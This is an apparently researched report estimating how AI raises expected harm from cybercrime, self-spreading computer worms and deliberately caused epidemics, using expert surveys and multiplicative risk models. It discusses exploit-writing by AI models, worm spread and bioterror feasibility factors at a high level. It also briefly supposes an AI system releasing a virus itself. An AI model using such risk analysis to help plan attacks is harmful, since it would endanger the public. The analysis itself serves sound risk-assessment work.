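P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Small improvements at every step of an attack can greatly increase its overall chance of success. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. If each step's success rate rises to 66%, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time, a relative increase of about 60%.

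To estimate uplift, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts, in effect, how likely an attacker is to complete a given step with help from an AI model that can solve a given task. They ask similar questions about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. The answers let them convert a model's test scores into an estimate of harm.

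Collecting those answers takes a lot of work. For the scenario of ransomware against small companies, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each estimate, then discussed them in a workshop and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

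In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. AI sometimes added harm mainly by increasing the number of attacks and sometimes by making them more successful or more damaging. Under the models, a future AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks in use would cause much more harm.

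Expected harm fell in only two cases, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, with less room for very high values, and that alone lowers the average. The falls may therefore come more from the method than from any real effect of AI.

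The size of the increases is much less certain than their direction. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three such quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

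Phishing shows the largest increase, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the test scores fit that scenario poorly. The models also assume that attackers can use AI without any safeguards and that defenders do not respond. The nine scenarios do not cover all cybercrime, so adding up their results would not show how much AI would add to the $500 billion.

### What the two largest worms cost

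The best evidence on very large attacks comes from two worms that caused damage around the world in 2017. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another, so its maker does not have to break into each machine. WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, locked its victims' files. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to companies elsewhere, made files unrecoverable. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, which may make them the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

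The NotPetya figure comes mainly from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the reported losses of eight companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared businesses that depended on those companies with similar businesses that did not, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total, $9.1 billion, is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. It may be too high because rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it leaves out Ukraine, which had about three-quarters of the infected computers. Halstead and Righetti also estimated the worldwide loss from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. They got only $2.6 billion, but they trust this estimate less because nobody can verify the claim.

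They found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total damage. If each of its 230,000 infections had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, the total would have been about $4 billion. That is probably an upper limit, since WannaCry did less harm to the machines it infected. Scaling up from the losses of English hospitals gives about $1 billion. Both figures are well below the $10 billion that some sources give.

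### How much worse a worm could be

Both attacks could easily have done more damage. WannaCry had a kill switch, which a researcher triggered after seven hours, stopping most of the harm. NotPetya's makers designed it to target mainly Ukraine. Software companies had also patched the flaws behind the attacks one to two months earlier, so many potential targets were already protected. Halstead and Righetti made three rough estimates of what worst-case versions would have cost in 2017 and compared them with scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's.

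| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| Let WannaCry spread for 2 to 13 more hours at its early pace | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| Apply Ukraine's reported loss of 0.5% of GDP to the whole world | $408 billion |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers, the share reportedly destroyed in Ukraine | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's scenarios (2019) | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The replacement estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, which at the assumed price of $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion. The corrected figure is still low because it includes only the cost of the machines.

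The multi-trillion-dollar result is much too high. WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours before the researcher stopped it, but no worm can keep up that pace once vulnerable machines run short and defenders disconnect their networks. Costs also grow more slowly than infections. A company may have to close when a tenth of its computers fail, so losing the rest adds less to the cost. For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $100 billion.

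The Lloyd's scenarios support a figure of that size. Lloyd's describes them as unlikely but plausible. In the mildest, a worm infects about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and causes $85 billion of damage. Lost output and consumption account for $50 billion, knock-on losses at other businesses for $26 billion, cleanup for $8 billion and ransoms for $1 billion. In the most severe, the worm reaches 613,000 companies, deletes their backups and causes $193 billion of damage. Lloyd's assumes that the worm relies on employees' mistakes to get into each company. WannaCry needed no such mistakes, so a similar worm might spread further. But security has improved since 2017, and Halstead and Righetti think damage on this scale is near the limit of what a worm could do today.

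These totals are not directly comparable with the $500 billion for cybercrime, which mostly excludes lost business. By that definition, the $85 billion scenario would count as about $9 billion, for clean-up and ransoms. A consistent comparison of a giant worm with a year of ordinary crime would include lost business on both sides or leave it out of both.

### Why such attacks are rare

Individual hackers used to launch major worms regularly. In a list of 17 such attacks since 1998, 13 are from before 2005 and only two, WannaCry and NotPetya, are from after 2008. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better security. They say the main remaining obstacle is making an "elite exploit", a program that can take control of a very common type of computer without its user doing anything. A worm needs one to spread quickly, and few people can make one.

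The two attacks of 2017 fit this explanation. The US National Security Agency had developed such programs in secret, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and both worms used them within about two months. High prices are further evidence that the task is hard. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for a single elite exploit and usually sell to governments. If the tens of thousands of professional hackers could make such exploits, the price would fall sharply.

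But the leak is also evidence of other obstacles. Anyone could use the programs for free, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang made a major worm with them. They may have had too little time, since most computers received the repairs within about three months. They may also have lacked the skill to do the rest of the work or the wish to cause so much damage. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave a professional hacker who already had an elite exploit a 7% chance of completing the other work within a year. The median expert put the chance at about zero. If AI helped only with the exploit, most hackers would still fail. Halstead and Righetti think an AI system that could write elite exploits would probably be good at the remaining programming too, and much of the added risk depends on whether they are right.

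### What AI would add

To estimate that risk, Halstead and Righetti imagine a study which finds that AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also assume that anyone can download the AI model and run it without safeguards. They compare this world with one in which AI has stopped improving.

Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members can launch a damaging worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If *p* is the result for a class, the chance of at least one attack by anyone is

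P(attack) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

If there were only two classes of attacker, with 10% and 20% chances of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding the two chances would give 30%, because it double-counts the years in which both attack. Multiplying the result by the damage from an attack gives the expected harm. The model counts only the first major worm each year, because that attack might lead others to copy it or prompt defenders to improve their security.

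Some of the inputs came from a survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded in July and August 2025. A second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17 respondents, four of them experts. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the evidence, which left out the researchers' own estimates to avoid influencing the answers. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the research.

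The model implies that the AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. Respondents in the first wave of the survey also estimated the risk directly, and the table gives their median answers for 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, without further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
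| The same, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The experts and the superforecasters both thought the capability would make a $10 billion attack at least three times as likely, which agrees fairly well with the risk model. From their answers about a world without further AI progress, Halstead and Righetti calculate a yearly risk of $2.4 billion for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' figure by 3.5 and the superforecasters' by 3, to match the increases in probability, adds about $6 billion and $2 billion a year.

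The answers about total damage imply a much larger increase, of $52 billion a year for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti give these answers less weight because their starting figures, $10 billion to $15 billion, are about ten times what the record since 2009 suggests. Part of the gap comes from extreme outcomes. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds several billion dollars to the yearly average. The lower estimates look more credible, since even the worst Lloyd's scenario stays below $200 billion. But a record with only two large attacks is too thin to rule out something worse, and if the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar worm were 0.1%, we would still expect to have seen none in seventeen years.

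The groups agreed on some estimates but differed widely on others. The median expert gave a team of ten experienced hackers a 1% chance of developing an elite exploit within a year without further AI progress, while the median superforecaster gave it a 25% chance. There were also so few respondents that a couple of different answers could have changed the medians substantially. The damage estimate is uncertain too. Halstead and Righetti set its upper end at $150 billion, but they give the lower end as $10 billion in one place and $1 billion in another.

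Taken at face value, an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year from worms is equivalent to a 0.2% to 2% increase in harm from ordinary cybercrime. If AI makes everyday fraud and theft even a few per cent worse, it probably adds more expected harm that way than through worms. The worm estimate also assumes that the capability exists and is free of safeguards. If the chance of that in a given year were 20%, the expected increase for that year would be $0.2 billion to $2 billion.

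### When the capability might arrive

The median survey forecast for when AI could do this was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, according to the summary of Halstead and Righetti, though the main text gives 2032 and 2030. The researchers now consider those forecasts conservative because AI improved so quickly after the survey.

In 2025, AI models were good at finding flaws in software but poor at writing programs that exploit them. When Anthropic tested exploit writing on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, produced 181 working exploits. Mythos also wrote powerful exploits for other systems, although none met every condition for an elite exploit. For example, one gave full control without any action by a user, but only on an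 operating system that few computers run.

Expert teams with large computing budgets produced these results, whereas the scenario concerns moderately skilled people working alone. Anthropic also gave Mythos only to selected organisations at first. The results therefore do not prove that the capability in the scenario exists yet. Still, Halstead and Righetti say it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos without safeguards would meet their standard.

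### What defenders gain

The SaferAI models and the worm model both leave out what defenders gain by using AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the company's Firefox browser. Fourteen were serious, equal to about a fifth of the serious Firefox flaws Mozilla had repaired in the previous year.

A patch protects people only once they install it, and AI does less to speed up installation. Between 2008 and 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a typical patch. Users have since become faster, and Microsoft reported in 2021 that 80–90% of Windows updates were in place within a month. But attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI has cut the time this takes from days or weeks to hours. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a new AI model with these skills to raise the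 risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months after its release.

After that, the balance may shift towards defenders. Software companies can use AI to check new products before selling them, and Halstead and Righetti think the benefits could begin to appear after six to twelve months, as people replace older software. The history of worms gives some support for this. After the outbreaks of the early 2000s, Microsoft began releasing fixes on a regular schedule and made automatic updates the default. The share of Windows XP users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%, and major worms became rare. But these improvements came after years of damage, and AI may keep finding new flaws in software that people already use.

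Repairing software does much less to prevent fraud, which causes a large part of the baseline losses and often involves no hacking. Banks and email providers can use AI to detect scams, but nobody has measured whether AI helps them more than it helps fraudsters. The net effect could be close to zero even if both sides gain a lot. If criminals' use of AI raised the $500 billion in losses by 20% and defenders' use then cut the new total by 15%, losses would end up at $510 billion.

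Even then, some victims would be much worse off. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that large companies and rich countries account for most cybersecurity spending, while small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries may benefit less from AI defences. Criminals could respond by attacking these less protected groups more often, so their losses could grow even while the world total fell.

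## Building an estimate of AI-assisted epidemic risk from its parts

Researchers can start from victims when they estimate the cost of cybercrime, but there are no victims of a deliberate epidemic to count. By one tally that Righetti cites, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and none of those attacks started an epidemic. To estimate how likely a deliberate epidemic is, researchers have to identify the steps that would lead to one, find some evidence for the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities.

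Righetti builds the estimate from six parts: the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt (*A*), the share who could do the laboratory work (*L*), the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory (*O*), the share who would try in a given year (*R*), the chance that a release becomes an epidemic (*E*), and the number of deaths if it does (*D*).

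expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

This is the formula *N* × *P* × *D* in more detail. *A* and *R* determine the number of attempts, while *L*, *O* and *E* make up the chance that an attempt succeeds. An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

The people fall into three groups: those with a PhD in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

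### How many people could do it

The headcount is the part of the estimate with the best evidence. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology PhDs a year. Righetti multiplies that by 16 to include graduates from earlier years whose skills are still current, by 0.6 to count only those who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which he raises to 150,000 after seeing a consultancy's private estimate, with a 90% interval of 40,000 to 400,000. The same method gives 20 million science and engineering graduates and 200 million others, with 90% intervals from about half to twice each figure.

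Experts disagree much more about the laboratory work. Some of those he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, and others that most novices could succeed with online help. He compares three kinds of evidence:

| Source | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve experts in a 2024 assessment | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| A larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute | 11% | 1% |
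| Error rates in other skilled work, such as surgery | 13% | 0.02% |
| Value in the model | 20% | 1% |

The error rates are only a sanity check, since surgery is a poor stand-in for virology. The survey figure accounts for most people giving up. Righetti estimates that, of those willing to work on such a project for a month, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. He bases this on past terrorist plots and the survey, and checks it against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. Graduates who last a year account for 63% of the group's expected successes.

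The third input is the share of people who succeed, although his summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The text defines it as a success rate, and he carries forward 22,000, or two-thirds, of the 33,000 PhDs able to do the laboratory work. The values are 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other groups.

Those values rest on comparisons with other crimes. Of 581 recorded attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% succeeded, but among individuals seeking biological agents only 10 of 48 did. Righetti uses plots against American presidents as a lower bound (2 of 32 injured or killed the target) and elaborate heists as an upper bound (18 of 23 succeeded). He also argues that anyone able to do the laboratory work would probably be better than average at the rest, so in the text he raises the figure for novices to 50%.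 The model's tables still use 26%, or 33% in one place.

### How many would try

A person counts as trying if they put in at least a month of serious effort to cause an epidemic. Righetti estimates that 0.3 per million biology PhDs try each year, along with 0.03 per million other science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million of everyone else. If people without the ability try at the same rates as people with it, two or three people worldwide make a serious attempt each year, and hardly any of them could succeed.

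The rate for graduates matters most to the estimate of what AI adds, but the evidence for it is weak. In one comparison, Righetti mistakenly puts the rate of presidential assassination plots at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The 32 plots took place over nearly 80 years in a country with an average of 175 million adults, or about 14 billion person-years. The correct rate is one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, as he calculates in an appendix.

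The other main comparison is with past terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic if they had been able to cause one. He counts about two graduates in 30 years and puts the rate at 0.01 per million, but two cases among 20 million people over 30 years is closer to 0.003 per million. A looser count of everyone recorded as pursuing a biological agent does give 0.01. However, one of the databases behind the stricter count lists only organisations, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and the model excludes organisations.

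Once corrected, these comparisons suggest a rate between a tenth and a third of the one in the model. The appendix's final estimate, which also takes into account how many people hold extreme beliefs and how often such people turn violent, is one in a billion, or 0.001 per million. At that rate, a graduate somewhere in the world would make an attempt every 50 years, compared with every 20 months at the rate in the model.

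One argument for the higher figure is that public records miss plots that police stop quietly or that the plotters abandon. For one toxin, official cases in the United States average about one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti the true number was above ten a year. Interest in a type of attack can also spread quickly after a well-publicised example.

It is also unclear whether typical lone attackers would want such a weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties without special expertise or resources, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over a gun. Most terrorists prefer simple methods that have worked before, and many would not want to kill people on their own side. But a few extremists have wanted to kill as many people as possible, and people acting alone have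 fewer allies they would want to avoid killing.

In the model, people with PhDs attempt attacks at ten times the rate of other graduates because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. The chief suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people, was a professional researcher. Several reviewers disagreed with the higher rate. They thought people with technical degrees are less prone to extremism, partly because they tend to be better off.

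### From a release to an epidemic

Most viruses would not cause an epidemic if someone released them. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that an attacker's release would cause one, with a 90% interval of 10–40%. He multiplies a 40% chance that any known design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. This gives 16%, which he rounds up. He explains little of his reasoning because the details could help an attacker, and he relies heavily on private conversations with experts, so outsiders cannot check this input the way they can check the others.

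He uses the record of natural epidemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths, with an interval of 100,000 to 10 million. Much of that average comes from a small chance of very large epidemics. A deliberate epidemic might kill more or fewer people than a natural one. Attackers might choose a virus that is easy to make rather than one that is especially deadly, but they would be trying to do harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely.

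### Multiplying the parts

The table multiplies the central values for each group, before any help from the AI capability.

| | Biology PhDs | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
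| People able to make a virus | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

Together the groups have about a 0.77% chance of producing an attack in a given year. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, or about one every 650 years. Biology PhDs account for three-quarters of that risk, although they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model.

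Righetti also gets 0.15%, but by simulation. The simulation draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results gives the 90% intervals. His headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median result. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives a higher figure, 3,750, and the average of all the runs would probably be higher still, because a few of them produce very large losses.

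### What AI changes

Righetti defines the AI capability by the results of two experiments. In the first, a randomised trial, graduates have three months in a laboratory to make a virus about as complex as influenza. Some use the best current AI without safeguards, and the rest have the internet and AI models from 2023. The AI crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. In the second, judges score attack plans that people write with AI, and their average score has to reach 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

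If AI crosses both thresholds, he raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for biology PhDs, and to 1% for everyone else. He also assumes that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try, because they would know their chances had improved. He leaves the success rate for the other obstacles unchanged. AI would help people overcome them, but the additional people who try would be less able on average, and he assumes the two effects cancel out.

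He also considers AI that helps find new viruses well enough that a panel of judges thinks a design would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. In this scenario, he raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic to about 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. The table gives his results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Without the AI capability | With help in the laboratory and with planning | With help finding new viruses too |
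|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

AI help with laboratory work and planning makes an epidemic seven times as likely. Help finding new viruses adds little to that chance but makes each epidemic much deadlier, so yearly deaths almost quadruple. The intervals are so wide that the top of the range without AI, 35,000 deaths, is well above the central estimate with laboratory and planning help.

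Multiplying the central values again gives 1.13% for laboratory and planning help, close to the simulation's 1.05%. Biology PhDs now account for about a fifth of the total risk and other graduates for three-fifths, so most of the increase comes from people who could not have caused an epidemic without AI help.

The 10-point rise may be too high. People in a trial have a reason to stay for the full three months, but Righetti estimates that only a third of would-be attackers would last that long. If the gain for graduates were 3 points instead of 10, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 0.7%. People who persisted longer than three months might gain more than trial participants, which would offset some of that reduction.

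The success rate for other obstacles is unsettled, and using the 50% from the text instead of 26% would raise the yearly chance with AI to nearly 2%.

### Why ability and willingness multiply

A biological attack requires someone who is both able and willing to carry it out. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing AI risks, repeats the researcher Holden Karnofsky's argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI could increase that number by giving the necessary skills to people who already want to use such a weapon.

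Suppose one person in 1,000 is able to carry out an attack and, independently, one in a million is willing. Then one person in a billion is both able and willing. If AI makes ability ten times as common, that share becomes ten times as large, or twenty times as large if willingness also doubles.

In the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic starts at 0.15%. The increase in ability alone would raise it to 0.68%, and the increase in willingness alone would raise it to 0.19%. These separate increases sum to 0.57 percentage points, but the two changes together add 0.98, because the additional people willing to cause an epidemic are also much more likely to be able to. About two-fifths of the risk with AI therefore depends on the assumption that willingness would double, for which there is no direct evidence. Some reviewers found this change too speculative and did not raise their estimate of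 willingness at all.

The rates of intent affect the baseline and the risk added by AI very differently. If biology PhDs were no more willing than other graduates, the baseline would fall by two-thirds, to 0.05%, but AI would still add almost 0.9 points. If instead everyone outside the PhD group were a tenth as willing as assumed in the model, which is roughly in line with the corrected comparisons for graduates, the baseline would barely change, at 0.12%. AI would raise it to only 0.32%, adding 0.2 points, a fifth of the original increase. The intentions of ordinary graduates therefore matter much more than those of specialists for decisions about safeguards.

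### Has AI crossed the laboratory threshold?

In a 2025 trial by the organisation Active Site, AI models did not make novices more successful in the laboratory. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of practice was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the 2025 result probably understates what current AI could do. But novices may still be unable to carry out correct advice, and only another trial could measure how much the improvement matters.

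Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. If they are right, the 1% baseline for graduates without AI may be too low. AI might also reach the 10-point threshold more easily, since more of what novices lack would be information. But the argument rests on professional judgement, and the experts Righetti interviewed, who had similar experience, disagreed with one another.

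Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uplift is also hard to measure in biology because the data are uncertain and results vary between settings. Even a clear result would cover only one of the six inputs. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far the field's tests of AI models are from an estimate of real-world risk. In this six-input model, the gap is mostly due to the other obstacles, the attackers' intentions and the behaviour of the virus, none of which a laboratory trial measures.

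### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters without telling him their opinions. He asked each reviewer to spend about five hours on the task and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. Reviewers gave a range for every input, saw the result the model calculated from their answers, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that result. Afterwards they read one another's reasons and could revise their answers.

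| | Without the AI capability | With help in the laboratory and with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, all 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Deaths per year, all 11 reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers' median increase was therefore 6,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's 12,000. The six experts alone estimated a smaller increase, from 5,000 deaths to 7,000, although they thought an epidemic would become three times as likely, rising from 0.2% to 0.6%. These answers don't fit together well, but each figure is the median answer to a separate question, and with six people the person in the middle can change from one question to the next. For AI that also helps find new viruses, the experts' median was 68,000 deaths,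 above Righetti's 52,000.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. They also disagreed more than the medians suggest. On some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. One reviewer did not think AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected a stronger effect than most people do. Their uncertainty grew with each step, with the typical range covering a factor of about ten for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for yearly deaths.

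### Attackers outside the model

Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI at this level, because the model covers only lone attackers and leaves out, for example, accidents by people who mean no harm.

He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, which leaves the most room for AI to improve their chances. The 2024 assessment gave a somewhat capable group a 40–50% chance of making a dangerous virus without new AI. Help with that step could raise the group's success rate to at most two and a half times its current level, while the model assumes an elevenfold rise for graduates. But a group or a state has more money and staff, and AI might help it make something worse than it could make now, a harm the model does not estimate.

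Including the attackers the model leaves out could only raise the total, but its figure for lone attackers could be too high. If ordinary graduates are as unwilling to attack as the corrected comparisons suggest, the added risk from lone attackers is a fifth of the model's figure, and nobody knows whether the omitted attackers would make up the difference.

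## What experts forecast, and how far to trust it

We can estimate the chance of a deliberate epidemic by multiplying six uncertain inputs or by asking knowledgeable people for an overall figure. Their answers can account for attackers that the six-input model omits, such as states and large terrorist groups, but it is harder to see how people arrived at their figures.

### The 2025 survey

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then answered again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

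The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The forecast rose to 1.5% a year, or one every 67 years, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Some other capabilities raised the forecast by about as much. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

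Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The institute recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a synthetic biology consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry more about the subject than the average biologist.

Righetti's model gives a similar rise, from 0.15% to 1.05%, but for a different set of events. It covers only epidemics caused by lone attackers, with more than 10,000 deaths, while the survey covers any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The two estimates are also not independent, because Righetti took some of his inputs from a survey by the same institute.

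The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't isolate uplift either. If AI passed the virology test early, it would probably have improved quickly at many other things, and respondents may have had those in mind too. The median expert's forecast was also lower if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus (1.25%) than if it passed the test (1.5%), although the first should be more alarming. Small differences between the scenarios therefore probably mean little.

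### A hundredfold disagreement in 2022

Experts and superforecasters agreed much less in an earlier exercise. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they made forecasts, read one another's reasons and tried to persuade one another. Williams summarizes the answers on biology in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In the final survey, the median specialist in biological risk gave a 1% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The medians were closer, at 3% and 0.8%, for an engineered pathogen that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

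The groups' estimates of extinction risk did not converge over four months of debate. The superforecasters cut theirs to about a tenth, while the specialists raised theirs slightly. But the organisers had kept these questions out of the team discussions because written arguments might have given attackers ideas. Also, only fourteen specialists started the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. The organisers had recruited some of the experts for their work on existential risk, so the group did not represent the field.

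The specialists' answers were hard to reconcile with one another. They expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did (3.4 against 2). Yet their median forecast for attacks with at least 100,000 deaths was zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by other actors. Williams suggests that respondents may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. The specialists may also have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a virus itself.

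The superforecasters' numbers are easier to compare with later work. They expected 0.038 attacks by terrorists or other non-state groups over the 28 years to 2050, or about 0.14% a year, which is almost the same as Righetti's baseline for lone attackers. They expected states to carry out four-fifths of the large attacks, and a state with its own scientists needs a chatbot's advice less than a novice does.

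### Why waiting will not settle it

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right many times. Superforecasters have done so mostly on questions that resolve within a short time, and Williams says it is still unknown whether their skill carries over to long-range forecasts. An event with a 0.3% chance of happening each year is so rare that they have almost no opportunity to show they can predict it.

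Suppose one forecaster says 0.3% a year and another says 1.5%. If ten years pass without an epidemic, the evidence favours the lower forecast by very little:

0.997¹⁰ ÷ 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 1.13

Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would now give the lower one a 53% chance of being the better one. Favouring it by ten to one would take about 190 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, but safeguards adopted then would come too late for its victims.

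Past forecasts of terrorism are little help. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Under the usual scoring rules, a forecast of 50% gets the same score whether or not the event happens. He also points out that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions.

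Even an epidemic might not settle the argument, because people could disagree about its cause, as they do with COVID-19. For questions about laboratory leaks, the 2022 organisers planned to ask a panel how likely a leak was and count a 30% chance as 0.3 of an event.

### The virology test

Researchers could check some forecasts much sooner. Most respondents in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match the best team on the virology test until after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched that team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most respondents had predicted.

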